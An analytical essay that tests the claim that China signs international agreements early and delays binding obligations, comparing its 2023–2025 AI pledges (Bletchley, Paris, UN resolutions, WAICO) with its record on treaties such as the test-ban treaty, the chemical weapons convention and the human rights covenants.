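# China's AI pledges of 2023 to 2025 and its record of joining treaties

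## What is the claim about China, and what would confirm or refute it?

Between November 2023 and February 2025 the Chinese government put its name to four international texts on artificial intelligence, and Chinese companies joined two sets of voluntary safety commitments:

- 1 November 2023: at a summit in Britain, China, 27 other countries and the European Union endorse *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published.
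- 21 March 2024: the UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI. The United States led the effort, and the German broadcaster DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) names China among the co-sponsors.
- May 2024: AI companies, Chinese developers among them, make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (the Seoul commitments).
- 1 July 2024: the General Assembly adopts a resolution that China proposed, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024).
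- December 2024: 17 Chinese companies sign AI Safety Commitments through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (the AIIA commitments).
- 11 February 2025: China supports the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, while the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign, as DW (2025) reported.

None of the six is a treaty, but China later signed one on AI. On 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

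### The pattern claim

A common view of Chinese diplomacy is that China signs early when signing is cheap and puts off obligations that bind. This is the pattern claim, and it has three parts:

- China signs early, ahead of most states that could sign.
- What China signs is cheap, because the text asks for little that China was not already doing.
- Binding obligations come late or never.

The claim needs all three. A state that quickly endorsed easy declarations and joined hard treaties would be an active joiner, and a state that joined everything late would be a cautious one.

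Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, applied a harsher version of the claim to AI in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024). They expect Beijing to help shape AI agreements that weaken American competitiveness, sign them, and then breach them. Their evidence comes from other fields. They write that China has made repeated climate pledges while building coal plants at a record rate, and that it voted for UN sanctions on North Korea that the G7 later asked it to stop undermining. The coal example fits the claimed pattern fairly well, if the pledges required little of China. The sanctions example doesn't fit, because Security Council sanctions bind UN members once adopted. The accusation there is that China promptly accepted a binding obligation and then failed to carry it out, which is a different fault from putting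 one off. The article also lists only failures, so readers can't judge from it how often China keeps its word.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from superhuman AI, is more hopeful about China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese experts. Yi Zeng told a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that there is not yet a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued in April 2025 for building trust and cooperation between the two countries. These remarks are evidence that people close to Chinese policy take the dangers seriously. But they don't commit the government to anything, so they are an even weaker signal of its intentions than an endorsement.

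### From endorsement to ratification

Whether an obligation binds a state depends on which legal step the state has taken. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. A text titled "declaration" could therefore be a treaty if the states meant it to create legal duties. The Bletchley and Paris texts, however, are political statements.

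A government that endorses such a text gives it political support but takes on no legal duty. Endorsement can be very quick. For the Paris statement, the Council of the European Union, where the member governments meet, opened a written procedure on 5 February 2025 and closed it at 19:09 the next day with every delegation in favour. The Council's notice, *End of written procedure* (2025), lists the statement under "NBI", EU shorthand for a non-binding instrument.

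Co-sponsorship means putting a state's name to a draft UN resolution before the General Assembly adopts it. It shows support but adds no legal duty, and General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations anyway. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law, points out that the March 2024 resolution set goals and principles but created no rules and started no process for drafting a binding instrument.

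Signature is the first formal step towards joining a treaty. Some treaties bind a state as soon as it signs, as Article 12 of the Vienna Convention allows, but most large multilateral treaties also require ratification. In that case, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a state that signs shows it is willing to continue the treaty-making process but does not yet consent to be bound.

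Signing a treaty before ratifying it does have one legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The duty is narrow. If several states signed a treaty to return looted paintings, a signatory that burned its paintings before ratifying would breach Article 18, because nothing would remain to return, but one that kept them in its museums would not. An early signature therefore commits a government to slightly more than an endorsement does, and the government can end that obligation by announcing that it will not join.

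Ratification is the later step by which a signatory agrees to be legally bound by the treaty. It normally takes effect when the state deposits a formal document, the instrument of ratification, with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Once the treaty is in force, Article 26 requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so.

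A state that never signed a treaty can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the list of treaty terms from South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO. Accession is possible only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree to it. Unless the treaty forbids it, a state that ratifies or accedes may also enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. A state that ratifies can therefore commit to less than it appears to.

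### Who decides in China

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of the national legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties. The treaty-procedure law, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes with an English translation, requires the committee to decide on six classes of agreement. They include political treaties, border treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and any agreement that the parties have made subject to ratification.

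After signature, the Foreign Ministry, alone or with another department, submits the treaty to the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council refers it to the Standing Committee, which decides whether to ratify it, and the president ratifies in accordance with that decision. The Foreign Ministry then deposits the instrument of ratification. Accession to a treaty in the same six classes also needs a Standing Committee decision. Less important agreements need only the State Council's approval.

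Under rules from 2022, officials must report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before China concludes them, according to China's State Council. In a country whose legislature can defy the government, a treaty may sit unratified for years against the government's wishes. That is a much weaker explanation for a delay in China, although a treaty that conflicts with Chinese law may have to wait while the legislature amends the law.

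The UN agreement on marine biodiversity in international waters went through all these steps. China signed it in September 2023, on the first day it could, and the Standing Committee decided to ratify it on 28 October 2025, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported. China deposited its instrument of ratification that December and became a party on 17 January 2026, the day the agreement entered into force. No state had obligations as a party before then, so the gap of more than two years between China's signature and its legal obligation is not in itself evidence that China delayed.

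### Four tests

That example is a reason to measure timing against other states rather than the calendar. "Early" should mean earlier than most states with the same opportunity. By that standard, several of the AI pledges are little evidence that China joins early. The countries at Bletchley all agreed the declaration together, and only New Zealand joined afterwards, in October 2024. The March 2024 resolution had 123 co-sponsors besides the United States, by the count in AP's *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024), so China did what almost two thirds of the 193 UN members did. For treaties, we can compare the time from opening to signature and the time from signature to ratification. If the pattern claim is right, China's first interval should be short and its second long. The claim would be weaker if China signs at about the same time as the typical state, or if it ratifies about as fast as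 comparable states do.

One test is whether a text required anything that China would not have done anyway. Nobody can observe this directly, but the laws and plans China had before the pledge are a reasonable guide. For instance, China's internet regulator issued rules on generative AI in July 2023, so China had already begun work on risk-based AI policies at home when the Bletchley countries agreed to do so that November. The kind of duty matters too. A duty to attend meetings, pay dues or file reports is a burden, but it leaves a state free to build what it likes. A substantive limit restricts what a state or its companies may build or do. The claim would be weaker if China had signed a text with a substantive limit that it had not already imposed on itself, or had changed its laws or projects to comply with one.

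China's refusals of non-binding texts also count against the claim, at least in its simple form. In 2026 China and the United States both stayed out of a non-binding declaration on military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives two reasons for China's decision. China believed the framework could entrench Western technological dominance, and it wanted to keep room for its own military AI. If that account is right, a text with no legal force can still have political drawbacks for China, so each pledge needs checking for both its legal force and its political consequences.

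Follow-through means what China did after the pledge. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a dated action that the pledge called for, that required a sacrifice, and that no earlier Chinese plan had scheduled. An action already under way would be much weaker evidence, since it would be equally consistent with a pledge that required no sacrifice. Evidence of failure is hard to find because a loosely worded promise is difficult to break. If China did break a clear one, this would support de la Bruyère and Picarsic's accusation of bad faith more directly than a claim about delay.

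The last test is how China behaved when a binding treaty was open to it. This is the most direct test of whether obligations come late, but it applies only if the treaty exists and China could have joined it on terms that other states accepted. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, adopted a convention on AI that the American Society of International Law's note calls the first binding international agreement regulating AI. China's absence from it supports the claim only if China had a realistic way to join. Prompt ratification or accession by China to a treaty with substantive limits would count against the claim.

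China's vote to ratify WAICO's founding agreement already rules out the crudest version of the claim, that China never accepts a binding agreement on AI. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee held the vote on 6 November 2026, which was 113 days after Wang Yi signed the agreement. China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). But China proposed the organisation and hosts it, and almost any government in that position would probably approve quickly. How much the vote weakens the claim depends on what the agreement obliges its members to do.

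### Obligations that nobody offered

The claim is hard to test mainly because governments produced many declarations on AI between 2023 and 2025 but very few treaties, so China had few binding obligations to accept or put off. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in January that the US and Chinese governments had agreed on little about regulating powerful AI, except for an understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. China's record over those years could have been much the same whether it was eager for binding rules or determined to avoid them.

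The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, urges Washington to talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing, because a country could cheat easily and with little risk of detection. Its two main precedents are Japan, which left the system of naval limits in 1934, and the Soviet Union, which secretly built biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them. Neither precedent involves China, and the argument would apply to any powerful rival. If Washington follows the advice, China will still have no binding American offer to accept or refuse.

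China's record in other fields partly gets around this problem, because China did have to decide whether to accept binding obligations in treaties on arms, trade and the environment. But that record may not carry over to AI. Kastner, Pearson and Rector, who study China's part in international regimes, argue that its approach depends on the strategic setting, and that it invests more in a regime when its alternatives are poor and leaves the work to others when its alternatives are good. If they are right, a slow ratification in one field is weak evidence about AI unless China's alternatives are similar in both.

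Negotiating records can also help test the claim, because a government can prevent a treaty by opposing the talks that would produce it. Chinese opposition to talks on a binding AI treaty would support the claim, even though there was no treaty for China to refuse. If other governments blocked the talks, the lack of a treaty is not evidence against China.

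## Does China's treaty record show early signatures and late obligations?

China's treaty record only partly shows a pattern of early signatures and late obligations. Of eleven major treaties on weapons, human rights and climate, just one, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), fits the pattern completely. China signed it on the day it opened for signature and has never ratified it. Of the other ten, China joined four late, joined four promptly and in full, signed one late without ratifying it, and stayed out of one.

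The table gives the dates and the gaps between them in whole months. Gaps that are still open are measured to December 2026. The UN secretary-general keeps the official records for nine of these treaties, and the United States, Britain and Russia keep them for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Treaty | Opened | China signed or acceded | Months after opening | China ratified | Months after signing | Substantive limit on China |
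|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights | Dec 1966 | Signed Oct 1997 | 370 | Mar 2001 | 41 | Slight: most duties are gradual |
| Covenant on civil and political rights | Dec 1966 | Signed Oct 1998 | 381 | No | 338 so far | Yes, if China ratifies |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Jul 1968 | Acceded Mar 1992 | 284 | Not needed | – | Partial: no help for other states' bombs, but China keeps its own |
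| Biological Weapons Convention | Apr 1972 | Acceded Nov 1984 | 151 | Not needed | – | Yes, but no inspections |
| UN climate convention | Jun 1992 | Signed Jun 1992 | 0 | Jan 1993 | 6 | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Jan 1993 | Signed Jan 1993 | 0 | Apr 1997 | 51 | Yes, with inspections |
| CTBT | Sep 1996 | Signed Sep 1996 | 0 | No | 362 so far | Yes, if China ratifies and the treaty enters into force |
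| Landmine ban | Dec 1997 | Never | 348 so far | – | – | None accepted |
| Kyoto Protocol | Mar 1998 | Signed May 1998 | 2 | Aug 2002 | 51 | No |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Jun 2013 | Acceded Jul 2020 | 85 | Not needed | – | Partial: bars some arms exports |
| Paris Agreement | Apr 2016 | Signed Apr 2016 | 0 | Sep 2016 | 4 | Slight: China sets its own target |

The figures for the three treaties from the 1960s somewhat overstate China's delay, because the People's Republic took over China's UN seat only in October 1971. The rival government in Taipei had signed both human rights covenants in 1967. Counting from October 1971 shortens the wait by 58 months for each covenant and 39 months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but all three waits still exceed twenty years.

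### Two gaps worked out

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires states to destroy any they have. China signed it on 13 January 1993, the day it opened for signature. China ratified it just over four years and three months later, on 25 April 1997, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Some states ratified much faster than China. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* shows that Albania ratified in May 1994 and Algeria in August 1995. But the convention took effect for all three on 29 April 1997, the day it entered into force and four days after China ratified. China's 51 months between signing and ratifying therefore did not make its obligations start later than Albania's, although early ratification does help bring a treaty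 into force.

China ratified the Paris Agreement far more quickly. It signed on 22 April 2016, the day the agreement opened for signature, according to *China*, a treaty list on the policy site AMP EID. It ratified four months and 12 days later, on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2016), the official notice of the ratification. The agreement entered into force that November.

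China also ratified the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the marine biodiversity agreement before they entered into force. So in every case here where China signed promptly and later ratified, it was a party from the day the treaty took effect.

The gap between signing and ratifying also doesn't grow with the burden a treaty imposes. China took 51 months to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened its chemical industry to international inspectors, and another 51 months to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, which set no emissions target for China. If Beijing used slow ratification to put off burdens, it should have ratified Kyoto much sooner. Kyoto may be a special case, though, since many governments waited for its detailed rules, which negotiators finished only in 2001.

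### Which treaties fit the claim

| Group | Treaties | Fit with the pattern claim |
|---|---|---|
| Late accession | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention, Arms Trade Treaty | Obligations came late, but so did everything else |
| Late signature, then ratification | Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights | Same as late accession |
| Prompt signature with ratification | Chemical Weapons Convention | Contradicts it |
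| Signature without ratification | CTBT, covenant on civil and political rights | The CTBT fits fully; China signed the covenant too late to fit |
| Early entry on terms that asked little | UN climate convention, Kyoto Protocol, Paris Agreement | Fits "early when cheap", but cannot show whether China puts off costly duties |
| Refusal | Landmine ban | China avoided the obligation without signing anything |

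China's record on the treaties it joined late looks like that of a cautious state. For example, China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and acceded seven years later. It was slow to accept the obligations, but it had no early signature to win it credit in the meantime. China was also not alone in joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty late, since France, another nuclear power that had stayed outside, acceded five months after China did.

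China joins climate treaties earlier than it joins other kinds. According to *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, a page from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, China signed the convention on 11 June 1992 and ratified it on 5 January 1993. Under the convention and the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries were to limit their emissions, while China, as a developing country, could increase its own. The Paris Agreement requires China to set a climate target, report on it and update it, but not to meet it. All three treaties are binding, so joining them shows that China doesn't avoid legal commitments as such, but it is much weaker evidence that China accepts legal limits.

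The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence of that. China accepted a ban on a whole class of weapons, with inspections, and did so on time. The ban itself may have required China to give up little. In a count by the Arms Control Association (1998), an American research group, China was not among the four states that had declared plans to destroy chemical weapons stockpiles, but it was among the ten that had declared old or abandoned chemical weapons. China also had something to gain by joining, because Japanese forces had left large numbers of these weapons there in the Second World War, and the convention makes the state that abandoned such weapons responsible for destroying them. But the inspections were an intrusion that no earlier Chinese policy had required, and they are enough to make this treaty a counterexample.

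China never signed the landmine ban. It instead ratified the amended mines protocol to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, which restricts how states use landmines but lets states keep them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China deposited its ratification in November 1998, less than a year after the ban opened for signature.

These eleven treaties are a small sample chosen for their fame, so the ministry's list, which covers arms control more broadly, is a useful check. It includes ten agreements that needed a further step after China signed them, among them protocols to three regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, a nuclear safety convention and two agreements on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. China completed eight of the ten. Of those, the Chemical Weapons Convention took the longest, at 51 months, while the conventional weapons convention took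 seven. The list shows no ratification for the other two, the CTBT and a protocol against illegal firearms that China signed in December 2002. China ratified the firearms protocol in 2023, about 21 years after signing. Very long delays happen in this field, but they are the exception.

### The test-ban treaty

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, of any size, anywhere. Countries negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996, and the General Assembly adopted it that September by 158 votes to 3. *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, stresses that China took part in the talks from beginning to end and was the second country to sign, after the United States.

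China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the first day it was open for signature. The United Nations' *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires*, the French version of the official record, lists 187 signatories, 71 of which signed that day. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* also lists Tonga, which signed and ratified in July 2026.

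Of the 71 first-day signatories, 36 had ratified by the end of February 2000, so the typical one took about three and a half years. Today 67 are parties. The exceptions are China, the United States, Iran and Russia. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. China's delay is therefore extreme among signatories as a whole, but not among the three largest nuclear powers.

No state has obligations as a party yet, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by all 44 states named in an annex, which had nuclear capabilities when the treaty was negotiated. Nine of these states are not parties. China, the United States, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. If China ratified, the treaty would still need the other eight.

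This makes the delay harder to interpret than it first appears. Until a treaty enters into force, a state that has ratified it has only the same interim duty as a signatory, so ratifying now would add little to China's legal duties until the other eight states also ratified. China therefore avoids little by waiting, and the obligation it is putting off might never take effect. But China still hasn't ratified, even though doing so would commit it to little more for now.

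When Beijing signed the treaty, it said it was ready to take steps to speed up ratification and entry into force. Thirty years later, on 30 July 2026, the spokesperson Mao Ning said that China supported early entry into force and was actively preparing at home to carry out the treaty, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Mao gave no reason for the delay and no date for ending it. Beijing has no independent legislature to win over, so preparation can't plausibly take three decades.

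China came closest to objecting to the treaty in the declaration it made on signing, which accepted verification under the treaty's terms but firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights, such as espionage, that infringed its sovereignty. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of monitoring stations, consultations about suspicious events, and on-site inspections. The network already operates, but inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force. By not ratifying, China helps keep inspectors away from its test site at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang. That may be why it hasn't ratified, but this is an inference, since Beijing has never given it as the reason. The declaration also called on the nuclear powers to give up nuclear deterrence and renounce first use, but it didn't make ratification conditional on either.

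China announced a moratorium on nuclear testing on 29 July 1996, after 45 known test explosions since 1964, and says it has kept to it ever since. Whether signing the treaty was a real concession depends on why China declared the moratorium. The announcement came eight weeks before China signed, so by then the treaty required nothing that China had not already decided to do. But the announcement also came in the last weeks of the negotiations, and Mao described the moratorium as a contribution to concluding the treaty. If China stopped testing because a ban was coming, the treaty did change what China did, and signing it was a substantial concession.

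### The American allegations

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, called this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the United States had said only that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

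China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the explosion occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75. The treaty's monitoring organisation confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. But its network can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the organisation could not identify their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nur area at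 the stated time. The signal's shape was consistent with an explosion, but some natural earthquakes look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

Satellite images were also inconclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March 2020 and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They note that Lop Nur is large, so a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, and that a test in those tunnels could have left no visible traces.

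DiNanno attributes the weak signal to decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang cites, the best recorded result reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, in a salt dome, while hard rock would allow a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of about 4 tons in salt, or 8 to 15 tons in rock. Both are far below the 500-ton threshold, so the monitoring network's failure to identify a test doesn't clear China. Even a test below 100 tons could help to check that a weapon is safe from accidental detonation, or to develop simple low-yield devices.

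Analysts also disagree about what would count as cheating. Liang writes that the negotiating states all understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that the treaty contains no agreed definition and that the zero-yield standard is an American interpretation that is hard to apply. A test with a yield of hundreds of tons would break the ban on either view, but an experiment that barely produces a self-sustaining chain reaction might break it only on the first.

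As of mid-February no other government had backed the American account, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported in late August that China and Russia both denied having tested. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September Wall Street Journal report that the American and Chinese governments had been holding quiet talks about China's growing arsenal amid American doubts about its compliance. In October China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that states must honour their commitments not to test, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

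If the allegation is true, China secretly broke a pledge it publicly urges on others, which would support de la Bruyère and Picarsic's charge of bad faith. Otherwise, China has kept to a real limit on its weapons programme for thirty years, even while expanding its arsenal and with no treaty in force to compel it. The pattern claim leaves out both possibilities because it considers only which documents China has signed and ratified. Conduct may matter more for AI, since a secret training run could be at least as hard to verify as a small muffled explosion.

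### The covenant on civil and political rights

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects rights including freedom of expression, a fair trial and freedom from arbitrary detention. The General Assembly opened it for signature in December 1966, together with its companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, according to the United Nations' *Status of the International Covenants on Human Rights* (2003). It has been in force since March 1976 and has 173 parties, according to *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a copy of the UN record in the legal database vLex.

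China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on 5 October 1998, 22 years after it came into force, so people who cite it as a case of early signing are mistaken. It does fit the pattern of late obligations, because China has still not ratified it. On the day China signed, Human Rights Watch (1998) welcomed the signature but noted that the government had announced no timetable for ratification. Fifteen years later, when China was seeking a seat on the UN Human Rights Council, Human Rights Watch (2013) complained that it had not ratified the covenant despite repeated promises to do so.

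Signing brought Beijing some immediate credit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights* presents the signature as proof of China's "firm determination" to protect human rights and as a way of marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The ministry also argues that states must respect universal rights but take each country's conditions into account, and that a developing country of 1.2 billion people has to put subsistence and development first, which could be read as a reason for going slowly. But it also says that China already has a fairly complete set of human rights laws and that its progress has laid a solid foundation for joining more human rights treaties, so by that account China had little reason to wait.

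China does ratify human rights treaties. *UN Treaty Bodies and China*, a page by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, lists six UN ones that China had joined by mid-2014, including the conventions against torture and racial discrimination. The closest comparison to the covenant on civil and political rights is its companion on economic, social and cultural rights. China signed that covenant in October 1997, a year before the civil and political one, and ratified it 41 months later. It attached a statement that it would apply the right to form trade unions in line with Chinese law, which allows only unions under the official federation. A government can meet most of the covenant's other duties by making progress as its resources permit.

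The civil and political covenant leaves much less leeway, because its duties apply at once and a UN committee reviews how each party carries them out. Sidney Jones of Human Rights Watch said in 1998 that China was violating almost every article. China could enter reservations, but the Vienna Convention rules out any that defeat a treaty's object and purpose, and the covenant would have little purpose left without free expression or fair trials. To comply, China would have to change how its courts, police and censors work.

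The burden of complying is the most likely explanation for the delay, and it supports the claim that China signs treaties early and takes on obligations late. It fits poorly with the harsher accusation that China joins agreements intending to break them. A government with that intention could have ratified the covenant years ago and ignored it, as some repressive governments have done. China instead accepted 28 years of criticism for not ratifying, which suggests that it sees a difference between signing a treaty and being bound by one.

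## What did China agree to at the Bletchley and Paris summits?

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, China agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and it promised to support research on the danger and to keep talking about it. The statement it endorsed in Paris in February 2025 contains much less about safety, and the declaration it endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 contains less still. None of the three texts restricts what a state or company may build, so endorsing them required little of China. China endorsed each one together with many other governments, which makes it harder to argue that it acted before others did.

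### The Bletchley Declaration, clause by clause

The declaration is mainly about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best available at the time. The table, based on the version published by the UK government, separates what the 28 countries and the European Union affirmed, what they resolved to do, and what they left to each country.

| Group | Subject | Key words | What China took on |
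|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | Safe, human-centric and trustworthy AI | "we affirm" | An opinion |
| Affirmed | Dangers of frontier models | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | An opinion |
| Affirmed | Human rights, privacy, fairness and bias | "needs to be addressed" | Nothing specific, since the clause names nobody to do it |
| Affirmed | Role of frontier developers | "particularly strong responsibility" | An opinion about companies |
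| Resolved | Cooperation on frontier risks | "intensify and sustain"; "as appropriate act" | More cooperation, and action only where China thinks it fitting |
| Resolved | An international research network | "resolve to support" | Support of no stated kind or amount |
| Resolved | A global dialogue | "resolve to sustain" | Further meetings |
| Left to each country | Safety policies | "respective"; "our approaches may differ" | A policy of China's own design |
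| Left to each country | Classifying risks | "could include"; "where appropriate" | Optional |
| Left to each country | Common principles and codes of conduct | "note the relevance of cooperation" | Optional |
| Left to each country | Openness by developers | "encourage" | No duty to make companies disclose anything |

The verb "resolve" appears four times in the Bletchley Declaration, and each time the countries resolve to work together, support research or keep talking. The declaration sets no deadline, budget or reporting duty. The only date it gives is 2024, when the countries hope to meet again.

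The affirmations still have some value. The countries name deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control" as sources of danger, and the second covers systems that act against their makers' intentions. They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Beijing would find it awkward to dismiss loss of control as a Western worry after endorsing this.

China was already doing most of what the declaration called for. On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the summit, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for testing AI according to its level of risk and keeping it under human control. The science ministry and nine other departments also finished new ethics rules that month, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The rules require outside experts to review some AI projects before development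 starts, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health.

Read strictly, the declaration called for one kind of policy that China did not yet have. Concordia AI noted that China's registration and security reviews did not then focus on frontier safety, and that a draft standard for generative AI dealt with content, discrimination and privacy. But a government that may follow its own "national circumstances" can point to almost any AI rule as its risk-based policy, so the declaration still required little change from China.

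The passage on rights was furthest from Chinese practice. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, said that China used its computer vision research for surveillance at home, "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" it signs up to abroad. China could endorse the passage without changing its practices, because the declaration provides no way to check compliance.

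### The invitation and Wu Zhaohui's speech

China's attendance was probably more politically difficult for both London and Beijing than the text was. In September the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that China would be welcome, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks if it excluded a leading AI nation, HuffPost UK reported. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the governing Conservative Party, objected that engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

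Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in a letter to reconsider. According to The Independent, she wrote that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed there, given its "cavalier attitude to international law". Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Truss's prediction is almost impossible to test because the declaration contains so few commitments that a government could break.

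Beijing had its own reason to hesitate, because on 17 October the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Two days before the summit, Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) described China's attendance as uncertain. China had accepted the invitation but seemed to be keeping the option to withdraw at the last minute.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit. He shared the opening stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had just imposed the chip limits. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called the Chinese officials' decision to come a "massive" gesture, according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023).

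Wu said that China was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides" and to contribute to an international mechanism with broad participation. He also called for stronger management of technological risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) gives more space to the delegation's promotion of Xi's initiative and its calls for more representation of developing countries and for governments to give development and security equal importance.

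Two of Wu's remarks were about China's dispute with the United States. He defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that China benefits from open release and that the second remark alluded to the chip limits. The summit therefore let Beijing air its complaints as well as its views on safety, which partly made up for the drawbacks of attending. In the published accounts of the speech, Wu offered no new Chinese policy, money or institution.

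On the second day, a smaller group discussed safety testing of frontier models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list, although Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit. Sunak described the arrangement as one among "like-minded" countries, according to Oman Observer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*.

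That phrase suggests that Britain did not invite China to join. If so, China's absence wasn't a refusal. The testing plan was also voluntary, and governments committed to develop their own testing only "depending on their circumstances". Still, the plan was more specific than the text China did endorse.

### Research and dialogue after Bletchley

The declaration called for joint research and dialogue, and China has taken part in both. The main research project was a report on the state of the science, which Britain proposed and all the attending countries welcomed. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, would lead the report, advised by a panel of representatives from the participating countries.

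This became the International AI Safety Report. Its interim edition of May 2024 lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's member of the panel. This is the kind of participation the declaration called for, but it is a small contribution, since a panel member comments on drafts and does not commit a government to the findings.

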